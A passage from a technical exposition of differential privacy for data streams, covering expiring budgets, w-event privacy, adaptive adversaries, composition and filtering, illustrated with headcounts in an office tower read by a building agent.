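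2 · Σ (1 + ℓ)^(λ−1), for ℓ from 0 to log₂(d + 1), rounded down.

With λ = 1, the loss grows as log d. A larger λ puts less noise in the long blocks, which makes the counts more accurate but weakens the protection of old entries. When λ is above 3/2, the expected squared error stays bounded however long the stream runs. The mechanism can also delay all its outputs by B steps. New entries then have perfect privacy for B steps, but the count can be too low by up to B.

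For λ ≥ 1, the largest error over T steps grows as (log T)/ε. Bairaktari and colleagues' lower bound shows that no mechanism with a constant guarantee can achieve that rate under pure privacy. Andersson and colleagues also prove that, even with expiration, a largest error of C requires 2C · g(2C − 1) to be at least log(T/(6C))/(2ε), so a very accurate mechanism must protect fairly recent entries much less.

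They compared privacy losses at the same accuracy, a mean squared error of 1,000 over a million steps, which is a typical error of about 32. Their baseline imitates a privacy budget that the system renews every 1,023 steps. In each round, it starts a new tree and publishes a fresh noisy total of all earlier data. The loss curves they computed from the actual blocks closely followed the theoretical curve. The table applies the formulas to their parameters and adds the doubling method at the same mean squared error.

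| Age of an entry | Doubling intervals | Expiration, λ = 1 | Expiration, λ = 2 | Renewed budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 minutes | 3.3 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 week | 3.3 | 5.5 | 12 | 2.2 |
| Nearly 2 years | 3.3 | 7.8 | 24 | 108 |

Renewal protects recent entries well, but its privacy loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Even with parameters chosen to minimise the final loss, that loss reaches about 49, and the first-round loss rises to 4.4. The loss grows more slowly under gradual expiration.

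Expiration does less well against doubling. With λ = 1, expiration protects an entry better for several hours but worse for the rest of the run, and an agent that keeps every output can easily wait until the protection is weaker. Expiration's better growth rate doesn't make up for this at a million steps. Expiration is worthwhile only if the owners care much more about the first hours than about the following years.

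### A limit for every window

The owners could limit the loss from everything that happens in one day instead of the loss from one event. This is w-event privacy, which Kellaris and colleagues introduced in 2014. *Dual Utilization of Perturbation for Stream Data Publication under Local Differential Privacy* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2025) defines two streams as neighbours if all their differences lie within w consecutive steps. The ordinary ε inequality must then hold for the entire output. If each step has its own noise and its own ε, it is enough for the εs in every window of w steps to add up to no more than the chosen total.

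For the quarter-hour headcount, a one-day window has w = 96. Splitting ε = 1 evenly gives each reading a budget of 1/96 and an average error of 96 people. The readings are usable at midday but not at night, and most of the privacy budget goes to readings that hardly differ from the one before.

*LDP-IDS* (2022) describes two methods that save budget in the same way as the threshold method for user-level privacy, by repeating the old value until a noisy comparison detects a large enough change. Here the change has to exceed the error that a new publication would add. The comparisons use part of the budget, and the two methods differ in how they allocate the rest:

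- Budget distribution gives each new publication a share that shrinks exponentially, for example half of what remains in the current window. If 0.5 is available for publications, the first ones get 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625, with average errors of 4, 8 and 16. The budget for a publication becomes available again once it has left the window.
- Budget absorption first gives every step an equal share. A new publication can also use the shares of earlier steps that repeated the old value. The mechanism then has to skip enough later steps to make up for the extra shares.

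Suppose absorption reserves half of ε = 1 for publications, so each quarter-hour's share is 1/192. The last publication was at 1.00 and used only its own share. At 7.00, the mechanism can use 24 shares, which gives ε = 0.125 and an average error of 8 people. But it must repeat that value for the next 23 readings. The agent gets a good count just before the morning rush and no new count until 13.00, when only one share is available and the average error would be 192 people.

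The comparisons are also a problem in a small building, because with the other half of the budget, each one has an average error of 192 people. The mechanism might detect most of the staff arriving, but not a few dozen leaving early. Both methods suit a large population whose size rarely changes.

People may also want different levels of protection. *Infinite Stream Estimation under Personalized w-Event Privacy* (2025) gives each person i their own window w_i and budget ε_i. Its personalised version of absorption gives each person a publication share of ε_i/(2w_i) per step. After a publication, the method waits until enough steps have passed to make up the extra shares for everyone, so one person who needs a long wait can delay new data about everybody. Before publishing again, it calculates each person's available budget and looks for the setting with the lowest error.

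*Personalized w-Event Privacy for Infinite Stream Estimation* (2026) lets these requirements change over time. Its absorption method calculates one limit from forward windows and another from the budget remaining in backward windows, and uses the smaller. In one example, a person has a forward budget of 2.4 over four steps. Half is available for publications, so the first step's share is 0.3. Anna could ask for a longer window during her sick leave, which would restrict future outputs but couldn't remove anything the agent already has.

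### A year of daily budgets

Suppose a caretaker lives in the tower and is there every day. The system provides w-event privacy with ε = 1 for any 24-hour period, and the agent keeps a year of output. By group privacy, the bound on ε for the caretaker's whole year is 365, which allows the odds to change by a factor with 159 digits. For Anna's 250 working days, the bound is 250.

How close the real loss comes to this bound depends on the mechanism. If it publishes one headcount a day with Laplace noise at ε = 1, and the agent knows where everyone else is, the agent's log-odds that the caretaker lives there rise by 0.37 a day on average. After 30 days, an agent that started with even odds would typically have reached about 60,000 to 1. If the mechanism instead spreads each day's ε evenly over 96 readings, the zCDP rule limits the year's loss to about 12 at δ = 10⁻⁶. Both mechanisms satisfy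 the same w-event guarantee, which only limits the caretaker's loss for the year to 365.

The same calculation applies when a system gives each person a budget of ε = 1 and renews it at midnight. A renewed budget can be even weaker in two ways. First, a visit from 22.00 to 2.00 can draw on two days' budgets and reach a loss of 2, while a sliding 24-hour window would limit it to 1. Second, the system may reuse old data after each renewal. The privacy loss for an entry made on 1 January could then grow by up to 1 a day and reach 365 by the end of the year. Under w-event privacy, the loss for that one entry never exceeds 1.

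Apple's early use of differential privacy is the best-known case of a renewed privacy budget. In 2017, Tang and colleagues examined how Apple collected data from users' devices under macOS 10.12. Jacobsen and Fawaz summarise the finding: Apple's implementation guaranteed privacy only within a single day, and each user's privacy loss could grow without limit over time. Andersson and colleagues describe renewal as a heuristic that some real systems use because the data are still valuable after the budget runs out.

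### New budget from new data

A growing database can receive new privacy budget without weakening the protection of old records. In block accounting, the system divides the data into blocks, such as one for each month, and gives each block its own budget. Every analysis uses up budget in the blocks it reads. When a block has no budget left, the system never reads it again. Sage, a machine-learning platform from 2019, uses this method.

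Suppose each month's badge records form a block with a privacy budget of ε = 1, and the owners retrain the agent's model of lift demand every month on the latest twelve blocks. Each training run uses 1/12 of the budget of every block it reads, so a block takes part in twelve runs before the system retires it. Each entry belongs to only one block, so its total privacy loss never exceeds 1, even if the owners retrain the model for fifty years. This relies on the rule for separate data sets that *Dual Utilization of Perturbation* calls parallel composition, under which the overall ε is the largest ε for any block, not the sum.

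If the budget were renewed every month, the January records could incur another ε of privacy loss each time. With blocks, only new records add budget. The model's accuracy then depends on how much data arrives, because the owners can't make up for a month with little data by reading old blocks again.

But someone who works in the tower for ten years has records in 120 blocks, so the bound for her whole history is 120. To protect her as a person, the owners could put all of each employee's records in one block. The system would then get new budget only when a new employee joined. Once Anna's budget ran out, the system could no longer use her past or future entries. If the same thousand people worked in the building every year, it would eventually be unable to count any of them.

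## When the observer's actions change the data

Thirty people are still in the tower at seven in the evening, and the building agent turns the heating down whenever a headcount reading falls below 20. At ε = 0.1, noise alone pushes a reading for thirty people below 20 about 18% of the time, so within an hour the agent is more likely than not to turn the heating down by mistake. Some of the thirty then get cold and go home, so the noise in one reading has lowered the true count used for the next.

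Most of the proofs so far assume that nobody alters the stream once it has begun. An agent that runs a building constantly violates this assumption, and a curious agent could exploit that. For example, it could switch off the lights on one floor until everyone except Anna has left, then read that floor's count. With exact counts, this is the differencing attack again, but now the agent creates the difference itself. Private counts protect Anna only if the guarantee still holds when the reader of the outputs also influences the inputs.

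### Offline, oblivious and adaptive streams

Researchers distinguish three models of how a stream reaches the mechanism.

| Model | What the mechanism knows when it publishes output t | What the inputs may depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The whole stream | Nothing the mechanism publishes |
| Oblivious | Inputs up to step t | Nothing the mechanism publishes |
| Adaptive | Inputs up to step t | All earlier outputs |

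The privacy condition is the same in the offline and oblivious models, because in both it compares two fixed streams. Only accuracy can differ, since an offline mechanism receives the whole stream before it answers.

The adaptive model needs a new privacy condition. If Anna's entry changes one output, the agent may act differently, which may change any later input. After a few hours, a run with Anna's entry and a run without it may have little data in common, so comparing two fixed streams no longer makes sense.

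### A game with one hidden choice

Jain and colleagues, in their paper on the price of continual observation, gave the first formal definition for this situation. They describe a game between the mechanism and an adversary. Before it starts, the game sets a hidden switch to L or R. Each step then works as follows:

1. The adversary chooses an input, using everything it has seen so far, and the game passes it to the mechanism.
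2. The mechanism publishes an output, and the adversary sees it.

At one step of its choice, the adversary submits a pair of inputs, x^(L) and x^(R), instead of a single input. The game passes on only the one that matches the switch and doesn't reveal which it was. Let V^(L) and V^(R) be the adversary's view under each setting, meaning the transcript together with the adversary's own random choices. The mechanism is private if, for every adversary and every set S of views,

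Pr[V^(L) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[V^(R) ∈ S] + δ,

and the same holds with L and R swapped.

In the tower, x^(L) could be a batch of badges that includes Anna's, and x^(R) the same batch without it. The adversary represents both the agent and the building, because it also decides who stays and who leaves after each reading. The guarantee has to hold for every possible response to cold offices, so the owners don't need to model how people respond. It also has to hold against an adversary that has unlimited computing power and knows everything except the mechanism's random draws. If the adversary chooses all its inputs before the first step, the game reduces to the oblivious definition.

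Since the adversary doesn't know the setting of the switch, Anna's entry can influence later inputs only through the outputs. The game covers the case where her entry raises a reading from 19.5 to 20.5, the agent leaves the heating on as a result, and fifteen people stay who would otherwise have left.

The original game allows one differing input, so it gives event-level privacy. *Improved Differential Privacy for SGD via Optimal Private Linear Operators* (Denisov, McMahan and colleagues, 2022) extends the game to other kinds of neighbours. The adversary builds two streams side by side, and at each step the game checks that they could still be the beginnings of neighbouring streams. *Concurrent Composition for Differentially Private Continual Mechanisms* (Henzinger, Safavi and Vadhan, 2024) makes this check a separate function that the designer chooses, such as one that checks for user-level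 neighbours.

The choice between the two levels matters more when the agent can act, because the agent may affect how many records a person produces. Suppose it closes the canteen for a year, so everyone has to leave the building once more each day. Anna then makes 750 entries instead of 500, and her event-level bound at ε = 0.1 per entry rises from 50 to 75. A user-level guarantee with a cap on entries stays the same.

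### Why pure privacy carries over

Denisov and colleagues prove that every mechanism that satisfies pure differential privacy in the oblivious model also satisfies it in the adaptive model, with the same ε.

The reason becomes clear if we look at one transcript at a time. Take a complete sequence of outputs, a, and hold the adversary's random choices fixed. Together they determine every input the adversary would have sent, and therefore two fixed neighbouring streams, x(a) and x′(a). The probability that the game produces a is the probability that the mechanism produces a on the matching stream. The oblivious guarantee gives

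Pr[M(x(a)) = a] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′(a)) = a],

and adding this up over all the transcripts in a set gives the adaptive guarantee. (For continuous outputs, probability densities take the place of probabilities.)

The earlier proof for the binary tree shows the same thing. Shifting a few noise draws hides Anna's entry and leaves every published total unchanged, so the agent acts the same way and the same people come and go.

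This argument fails for approximate privacy. In the oblivious model, the transcripts that break the ε bound for any one pair of streams have a total probability of at most δ, but different pairs may have different bad transcripts. An adaptive adversary can use the outputs it has already seen to choose inputs that lead to a pair of streams for which the current transcript is bad. It can therefore reach a bad transcript with probability much higher than δ.

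### A random string that comes back

Bun and colleagues give a simple example of how badly privacy can fail when the observer can influence the data. A mechanism holding a sensitive dataset publishes a random string of λ bits at the first step. After that, it publishes 0 at every step unless the latest input equals the string, in which case it publishes the whole dataset.

Suppose each input is the code on a visitor's pass, λ = 40, and the mechanism runs every 15 minutes for a year. If the codes are all fixed in advance, the chance that any of them matches the string is at most 35,040/2⁴⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻⁸. The mechanism is therefore private in the oblivious model, with ε = 0 and δ equal to that bound. But an agent that issues the passes can read the string, print it on the next pass and receive the entire dataset at the second step.

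This mechanism is contrived, but Denisov and colleagues show that adaptive privacy can also fail for mechanisms that only add noise from a predetermined distribution. Suppose a counter publishes the number of entries in each minute for two years. It adds Laplace noise in every minute except one, which it picks at random, and before the first minute it publishes a number identifying that minute. An entry at a fixed time has about a one in a million chance of falling in the unprotected minute, so the counter is private in the oblivious model with δ ≈ 10⁻⁶. But an agent that can ask Anna to collect a parcel at a particular time can choose the unprotected minute and learn for certain whether she came.

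Replaying old badge logs through either mechanism would almost never expose the flaw, because recorded data doesn't change in response to new outputs. For a mechanism with δ above 0, the owners therefore need a privacy proof for the adaptive model before they let an agent act on its outputs.

### Counters that stay private

Such proofs exist for the main mechanisms in this field. Jain and colleagues prove that the binary tree is private in the adaptive model with either Laplace or normal noise. Their proof uses a simulator that runs the tree without access to the switch's setting in the game.

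In the eight-minute tree, suppose the adversary submits its pair in minute 6, with Anna's entry on one side and nothing on the other. Eleven of the 15 subtotals don't include minute 6, so the simulator can compute them and add noise itself. For each of the other four, it needs one noisy copy of a secret bit, which is 1 if Anna entered and 0 if she didn't. To each copy it adds everyone else's entries, which it knows because the adversary submitted them openly. The adversary therefore sees only post-processing of four noisy copies of one bit, however it chose the other entries. The tree's noise is large enough to protect all four copies within the total ε.

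The same proof method works for mechanisms that recompute an answer at regular intervals and repeat it in between. This includes both of the paper's mechanisms for MaxSum and SumSelect, so their accuracy bounds also hold when their outputs affect the stream.

Privacy is less obvious for matrix factorisations. The mechanism publishes L(Rx + z), and a row of R may combine counts from different times. For example, the tree that uses subtraction can compute its eighth output from a subtotal that includes the ninth reading. The usual privacy proof treats Rx + z as a single release about fixed data, but here the ninth reading may depend on the eighth output.

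Denisov and colleagues solve this problem for normal noise, using the fact that a rotation doesn't change the distribution of independent normal draws with equal variance. They can rotate any factorisation into one where each noisy combination uses only counts that have already arrived, and the outputs keep the same distribution. So if the original mechanism is private in the oblivious model, it is private in the adaptive model with the same ε and δ. Factorisations with Laplace noise have pure privacy, which carries over to the adaptive model without the rotation. The two results cover all the running counters described earlier for streams with a known end.

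Adaptive inputs don't make these counters less accurate either, because the difference between a published total and the true total is a sum of noise draws, whatever entries arrive. But an agent that acts only on unusual readings will mostly act when the noise is unusual too, as happened to the people in the cold office.

Denisov and colleagues focused on machine learning, where adaptive inputs are unavoidable. Basic gradient descent trains a model by repeatedly adding small corrections, called gradients, so the current model depends on the running total of gradients. Each new gradient depends on the current model, and hence on the noise in earlier totals, even if the training data never change. In their experiments on language models with user-level privacy, the best earlier single-pass method was less accurate than non-private training, and better factorisations closed about two-thirds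 of that gap.

### A task that adaptive inputs make impossible

An algorithm that remains private in the adaptive model may still be less accurate there than in the oblivious model. Jain and colleagues asked whether any problem is much harder in the adaptive model, and Bun and colleagues found the first such problem in 2026.

Their task starts with d people who each contribute one private bit, +1 or −1, and together these form a list b. After that, public-looking lists v₁, v₂, … of the same length arrive one at a time. (Each list is also one person's data, so the mechanism has to protect it as well.) After each arrival, the mechanism must publish a list y of +1s and −1s that satisfies

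|⟨y − αb, v⟩| ≤ α²d/100

for v = b and for every list v so far. Here ⟨·, ·⟩ means multiplying two lists position by position and adding up the results, and α is a number between 0 and 1/2. With α = 0.1, y has to agree with b in about 55% of positions. It must not resemble any of the other lists, except as far as their own resemblance to b explains.

In the oblivious model, randomised response solves this with a single draw. The mechanism copies each bit of b with probability (1 + α)/2 and flips it otherwise, then stores the result, y, and publishes it at every step. At α = 0.1, the copying probability is 0.55 and ε is about 0.2. The average of y is αb, so for any list fixed in advance, ⟨y − αb, v⟩ is a sum of d independent errors. These errors tend to cancel, so the sum is typically about √d, while the tolerance grows in proportion to d.

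With ten billion people, the tolerance is a million and the typical error is 100,000. The probability of exceeding the tolerance is below 4 × 10⁻²² for each list, so the same y could be used for a trillion lists with a chance of failure below one in a billion. In general, the number of lists one y can be used for grows exponentially with d.

An adaptive adversary defeats this mechanism at the second step by sending y back as the next list. The mechanism must now publish a list that agrees with y in only about 50.5% of positions, but its stored answer is y itself, which agrees in all of them. The stored answer is still private, because pure privacy carries over to adaptive inputs, but it is no longer accurate.

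To stay accurate, a mechanism has to produce a new list each time, and the adversary can keep sending the latest one back. Each new list agrees slightly with b, but apart from what that explains, it hardly agrees with the earlier lists. Anna's phone was in the same situation when it drew fresh noise every day. The adversary takes the majority value at each position across all the lists, and after about 100/α² steps, or 10,000 at α = 0.1, the result matches at least 89% of b.

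To turn this into a privacy violation, the adversary puts its hidden pair at a random position in b. The mechanism's input doesn't reveal which bit is the test, so the mechanism can't give that bit special protection, and the adversary guesses it correctly almost 90% of the time. Differential privacy with ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.05 would limit the success rate to about 57%, so no mechanism with those parameters can stay accurate for more than a constant number of steps, however large d is.

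The task is artificial, and at α = 0.1 the calculation for the oblivious mechanism requires more people than there are on Earth. Bun and colleagues leave open whether a more natural problem shows a similar gap. Choosing the quietest entrance for deliveries may be one. Li and colleagues found that the error for this problem is small on fixed streams and much larger when visitors respond, though only if the mechanism may also make a relative error.

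A second open question is whether there is a task for which every accurate mechanism that is private in the oblivious model leaks badly in the adaptive one. Accuracy on such a task would have to require approximate privacy, since a mechanism with pure privacy can't leak in this way.

### The cost of not knowing the future

In *Lower Bounds for Differential Privacy Under Continual Observation and Online Threshold Queries*, Cohen, Lyu and colleagues (2024) study the gap between the offline and oblivious models for running counts of rare events, such as openings of the fire door. The error for n events needs to grow only as log T + (log n)².

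With approximate privacy, an offline mechanism can replace the log T with a factor of about log* T, multiplied by powers of log n. The function log* T counts how many times you have to take the logarithm before the result is 1 or less. It is 5 for a stream with one step per minute for two years, and still 5 for a stream of 2^65,536 steps. Cohen and colleagues prove that a mechanism without knowledge of the future can't achieve this, because its error must grow at least as fast as the smaller of n and log T.

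The proof uses an even simpler device, an alarm that must stay silent until k/2 events have happened and must go off by event k. For k up to half of log T, no mechanism with ε = 0.1 and δ ≤ 1/(100k) can meet both requirements with 99% reliability. For a stream with one step per minute over two years, k is at most 10, and with ε = 0.1 even a single count at the end couldn't reliably distinguish ten events from none. The theorem therefore sets no further limit for the tower, but it describes how the error grows on far longer streams.

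The gap also depends on events being rare. When events are frequent, the bounds of Bairaktari and colleagues imply that even a mechanism with access to the whole stream must have a large error.

The same technique shows that privacy can force a learner to make more mistakes. Suppose exactly one badge among T is faulty, and at each step a learner publishes a rule for predicting which badges are faulty. Without privacy, the learner can predict that every badge works until it meets the faulty one, making only one mistake. If its published rules must be private, it must make on the order of log T mistakes on some sequences. The number of mistakes need not grow with T if the learner publishes only its prediction for the current badge and each person's privacy guarantee excludes the prediction about their own badge, as in joint differential privacy.

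### Changing the question instead of the data

An agent that asks questions about a fixed register can also adapt by choosing each question after seeing earlier answers, but it has less power because it cannot change the records. The composition rules for the daily questions already allow adaptive choices, so the main problem is accuracy.

Nikolov and Tang (2026), in *Private Online Release of Adaptive Linear Queries*, study linear queries, which assign a number to every possible record and sum those numbers over the records in the dataset. A count is the special case where the numbers are 0 and 1. An earlier mechanism by Nikolov, Tang and Ullman builds a matrix factorisation one query at a time, storing noisy answers to a set of basic queries and combining them to answer each new one. The mechanism remains private however the agent chooses its queries, but its accuracy can fail.

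Suppose the mechanism has stored 100 noisy answers, and the agent has worked out much of their noise from facts it already knew. A query chosen in advance would combine positive and negative errors, which partly cancel. The agent can instead choose a query that gives positive weight to the positive errors and negative weight to the negative ones, so the errors add up. If it knew the noise exactly, this could make the total error about ten times (√100) larger.

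Nikolov and Tang's new mechanism keeps a public estimate of the data and answers from it whenever the estimate passes a private accuracy test. If the test fails, the mechanism publishes a fresh noisy answer and uses it to correct the estimate. It then moves that direction of the data into a separate layer, so later corrections in the original layer can't undo this one. Only failed tests use up the privacy budget, and the number of failures stays limited because each layer has far fewer dimensions than the one before.

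For large datasets, the error is at most a power of log N times the best offline error, where N is the number of possible records. Adaptive questions therefore add little error compared with questions known in advance, but the paper also proves that answering queries as they arrive unavoidably increases the error by a factor of roughly √(log N). This is consistent with the result for the artificial task, where the adversary changes the data and the answers are not sums.

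### Several streams at once

The tower may publish an entry count, headcounts by floor and an alarm for crowded lifts, each from its own mechanism. The agent reads them in turn, and a jump in one leads it to act in ways that change the data for another. Even if each mechanism is private against an agent that uses only that mechanism, it doesn't immediately follow that privacy holds when the agent uses all of them together. By the time the agent returns to the entry count, it has learned things from the lift alarm that the privacy proof for the entry count doesn't cover.

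Henzinger and colleagues prove that this interleaving adds no privacy loss if each mechanism is private in the adaptive model and its ε and δ are fixed in advance. The total loss is the same as for single, non-interactive answers with those parameters. Four streams at ε = 0.25 therefore have a total ε of at most 1, regardless of the order in which the agent reads them or how it responds. The tighter composition rules also apply, as do privacy filters for streams that the agent opens along the way.

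The proof reduces each mechanism's conversation with the agent to a single answer about a secret bit, which records whether Anna's data are in the streams. The answer reveals the bit with probability δ and is otherwise a randomised response at ε. Henzinger and colleagues show that this answer is enough to simulate the mechanism's entire conversation with the agent. All the interleaved conversations can therefore be produced by post-processing one answer per mechanism, and the ordinary composition rules apply to those answers.

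Streams with separate data are more complicated. Suppose the agent can open a new private counter whenever it likes, and Anna's entry goes into only one of them. With pure privacy, parallel composition applies as it did to the monthly blocks, so her loss is the ε of that one counter. With approximate privacy, her loss can also depend on the δs of all the other counters.

The paper's counterexample is a mechanism that fails with probability δ after its first input. If it fails, it outputs a failure message and then publishes its second input in full. The agent opens many copies, sends each a harmless first input, and sends Anna's entry to the first copy that outputs a failure message. If δ = 10⁻⁶ and the agent opens a copy every minute for two years, the chance that at least one fails is about 65%. If the owners had assigned Anna to a copy in advance, her risk would have been one in a million.

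To prevent this, the owners have to budget δ across all the counters, including those that never receive Anna's data. For a total of 10⁻⁶ across a million counters, each needs a δ of about 10⁻¹². With Gaussian noise at ε = 1, the smaller δ raises the standard deviation by a little more than half. The problem doesn't arise if each mechanism receives all its data at the start and the agent can choose only the questions.

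These results also help with mechanisms built from smaller private parts. A histogram mechanism by Henzinger, Sricharan and Steiner runs several counters alongside threshold tests. The counters and tests affect each other's inputs through their outputs, so they face adaptive inputs even when the outside stream is fixed. The new theorems gave the first proof that the approximate version of this mechanism is private against an adaptive adversary.

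Henzinger and colleagues give conditions that a programmer can check in such a design. The software may use raw data only to prepare inputs for the private components. Everything else, such as what to publish and when to start another counter, must depend only on outputs that are already private. In the tower, the software may start a lift counter because a noisy headcount is high, but not because the badge log shows that a particular person has arrived.

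### Effects that bypass the outputs

The adaptive game covers every effect that Anna's entry has through the published outputs, but her presence can also change later records directly. Suppose she is expecting four visitors. Reception activates their passes if she badges in and sends them away if she stays at home. Their entries depend on whether she came, even if the agent never looks at a reading.

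No adversary in the original game can represent this, because it would have to submit the visitors' entries only when the switch is set to Anna's side, and it doesn't know the setting. The event-level guarantee therefore compares a day when Anna and her visitors come with a day when only the visitors come, and the latter could never happen. As with correlated records, an observer who knows about the meeting can use all five entries as evidence about Anna.

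The extended versions of the game can include the visitors if the owners define neighbours that differ in Anna's entry and up to four later ones. Under pure privacy, a mechanism that protects each entry at ε = 0.1 then protects all five entries together at ε = 0.5. At that level, the output can raise a guess from 50% to 62%. The owners can bring the group's ε back to 0.1 by using five times as much noise.

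This works only if they can limit how many records one event may change. If Anna sets off the fire alarm and a thousand people leave, the records with and without the alarm differ by the entire headcount. For a thousand changed records, the bound is 100, and noise large enough to hide the evacuation would make the readings useless on all other days.

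## What the guarantee does not hide: totals and the state of the world

An evacuation shows up in the headcounts because differential privacy isn't designed to hide it. The tower's owners might add noise to keep the agent from learning about Anna, or to keep it from learning what is happening in the building. Differential privacy serves the first aim but deliberately lets the agent learn about the building, because statistics that revealed nothing about a population would be useless.

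The standard example, which Dwork and Roth use, is a medical study that finds that smoking causes cancer. An insurer that knows a man smokes may raise his premiums after reading it. The insurer now knows more about him, but Dwork and Roth don't count this as a breach of his privacy, because the study would have reached the same conclusion without his data. Dwork (2011) uses a similar example of a smoker called Mary to show how hard it is to separate harm from usefulness, because the finding that raises Mary's premiums also persuades her to join a programme to quit smoking.

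In 1977, the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a stricter guarantee, under which a database would reveal nothing about a person that an observer couldn't learn without it. Dwork proves in *Differential Privacy* that a formal version of this is impossible, and that by a variant of the result, even people who are not in the database can lose privacy. Suppose a café owner across the street closes whenever the tower is empty. An agent that knows this habit can infer from a low headcount that she has closed, although she has never had a badge. Differential privacy limits only the added risk from being in the data, which is zero for her because she isn't in it.

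### Occupied or empty

Suppose 200 people are in the tower on an ordinary Saturday and nobody is there on a public holiday. The system protects each badge at ε = 0.1, so every reading has Laplace noise of scale 10. If the agent assumes the building is occupied whenever a reading is above 100, it is wrong only when the noise exceeds 100 in the wrong direction, which has probability ½ · e^−10, or about one in 44,000.

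Group privacy limits the change in the odds to a factor of e^20, about 485 million. When 200 people are inside, half of all readings are 200 or higher, and each of those alone changes the odds by the full factor.

To hide whether the tower is occupied, the owners would have to treat a building with 200 people and an empty one as neighbours. The sensitivity would be 200 and the noise scale 2,000. The agent's best guess from one reading would be right only 52.4% of the time, but the readings would be off by 2,000 people on average, too inaccurate for the agent to run the heating. Even this much noise wouldn't hide a long closure, because after eight days the agent could average the readings and guess correctly about 84% of the time.

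The guarantee protects a fact only as far as the neighbouring relation covers every record the fact affects. The table applies this rule to one reading at ε = 0.1 per badge, for an agent that starts with even odds and knows how many other people are inside.

| Fact | Badges it affects | Most that the odds can change by | How often the best guess is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna is in | 1 | a factor of 1.1 | 52.4% |
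| A team of six is in | 6 | 1.8 | 63% |
| A floor of 25 people is in use | 25 | 12 | 86% |
| The tower is occupied | 200 | 485 million | 99.998% |

A fact about the surroundings can be well hidden if it depends on a single record. If only one guard works at night, one reading gives the agent little idea whether she is there, even though her absence could matter greatly to the building's security.

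### Secrets about a whole dataset

Owners may have good reasons to hide a total. Chen and Ohrimenko (2022), in *Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms*, mention a hospital that wants to share treatment data without revealing its patients' overall demographics. They also mention Lebanon, which has not held a national census since 1932 because the balance between religions is sensitive. Group privacy works poorly in such cases because the results are usually accurate enough to be useful only when the group is small compared with the dataset.

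They use distribution privacy instead. The designer lists pairs of probability distributions, θ and θ′, that could have produced the whole dataset X and that the observer must not be able to tell apart. For each pair, in both directions, the mechanism must satisfy

Pr[M(X) ∈ S | θ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(X) ∈ S | θ′] + δ.

*Attribute Privacy* (2020) presents the first formal framework for hiding global properties of data. It distinguishes between hiding a property of one particular dataset and hiding a property of the distribution behind it. Like Pufferfish privacy, this kind of protection depends on assumptions about how the data arise.

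The noise depends on how much the secret changes the published statistic. The statistic's distribution under θ can be turned into its distribution under θ′ by moving probability between values, with the longest move kept as short as possible. Laplace noise with a scale of that longest move divided by ε is enough. Suppose a firm in the tower is preparing a secret merger, which adds ten people to the headcount at eight in the evening but doesn't affect midday. At ε = 0.1, noise of scale 100 hides the merger in one evening reading, and the midday readings need no extra noise. For "occupied or empty", the longest move is 200, so the noise scale is again 2,000. The new definition can't help there because the secret is almost the same as the published number.

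Rare values can make the longest move misleadingly large. In one of Chen and Ohrimenko's examples, the longest move is 97, but it falls to 1 if the mechanism may ignore a tenth of the probability, which makes δ 0.1. In their experiments, the mechanisms made an attack on global properties less effective and were much more accurate than a baseline that used group privacy.

### Neighbours that differ in a whole trajectory

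Control engineers work with signals that may never end, such as a household's power use or a car's position. Le Ny and Pappas (2012), in *Differentially Private Filtering*, protect such signals by limiting how much neighbours can differ in total. Two sets of signals are neighbours if they differ only in one participant's signal, u in one set and u′ in the other, and

√(Σₜ (uₜ − u′ₜ)²) ≤ ρ,

where the sum covers the whole run and ρ is a fixed distance.

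The system publishes the output of a filter, such as a moving average. If neighbouring inputs are at most ρ apart and the filter never increases the distance between two signals by more than a factor of γ, the outputs are at most γρ apart over the entire run, however long it lasts. Adding normal noise with a standard deviation of κγρ at every step is therefore enough for (ε, δ)-differential privacy, where κ depends only on ε and δ. Under the paper's formula, κ is about 4.9 at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶. The noise doesn't have to grow over time, and nobody has to know the length of the run in advance.

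The main example is a road with 200 cars that report their positions once a second. The system publishes the average speed, with ρ = 100 metres, ε = ln 3 and a relatively large δ of 0.05. Adding noise after the filter gave a typical error of 2.4 km/h. When each car added noise to its own reports instead, drivers didn't have to trust the system, but the error rose to almost 26 km/h. Redesigning the filter to allow for that noise reduced the error to 0.31 km/h, though the filter then needed more than a minute to recover from a wrong starting value. Anyone who sees the published speeds learns the state of the road quite accurately, which is the purpose of the system.

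The protection for a single car is also limited. A displacement of 100 metres for one second uses up the whole distance ρ, as does one of 10 metres for 100 seconds. If a driver parks 100 metres further along for an hour, the distance between the two trajectories is 100 × √3,600 = 6,000 metres, sixty times what the guarantee covers. In general, an offset of 1 held for n steps has a distance of √n, which eventually exceeds any fixed ρ.

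In the tower, Anna's signal is 1 when she is in and 0 when she is out. A working day changes 32 readings, so hiding it requires ρ = √32, or about 5.7. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the headcount then needs noise with a standard deviation of about 27, and this level stays the same forever. The next table shows how well an agent could guess whether Anna works in the tower at all, if it started with even odds and knew everyone else's movements and the hours she would work there.

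| Time since she would have started | Distance between the two signals | How often the best guess is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 working day | 5.7 | 54% |
| 20 working days | 25 | 68% |
| 1 year | 89 | 95% |
| 10 years | 283 | over 99.9999% |

Measuring distance differently doesn't solve this. If neighbours could differ by 1 at every step forever, their true headcounts could also differ at every step, and no constant amount of noise would be enough.

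Le Ny and Pappas also consider streams in which neighbours differ in one event. The noise then depends on how long the filter's output reflects an event. Suppose each entry adds 1 to a score that loses a tenth of its value every quarter hour. The entry contributes 1, then 0.9, then 0.81 and so on, and the square root of the sum of the squares of these contributions is 2.3. Normal noise with a standard deviation of about 11 protects every entry at ε = 1 for an unlimited time. In a running total, each entry keeps contributing 1, so the sum of squares grows without limit.

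The filter can be split into two parts with noise added between them, much as in matrix factorisation. In one example, this reduced the mean squared error from about 30 to 5.8, and using public knowledge about the signal reduced it to 4.6. *On Differentially Private Filtering for Event Streams* (2013) extends the event-level guarantee to events of any size up to d, with noise proportional to d. *Differentially Private Cloud-Based Multi-Agent Optimization with Constraints* (2017) applies the trajectory approach to agents that solve a problem together through a cloud computer. Both methods still hide only a bounded change in the input.

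### How much information gets through

Mutual information measures how much, on average, one quantity reveals about another. Its unit here is the nat, and one bit equals about 0.69 nats. Cuff and Yu (2016), in *Differential Privacy as a Mutual Information Constraint*, prove that an output with pure privacy at ε reveals at most

min(ε, ε²) nats

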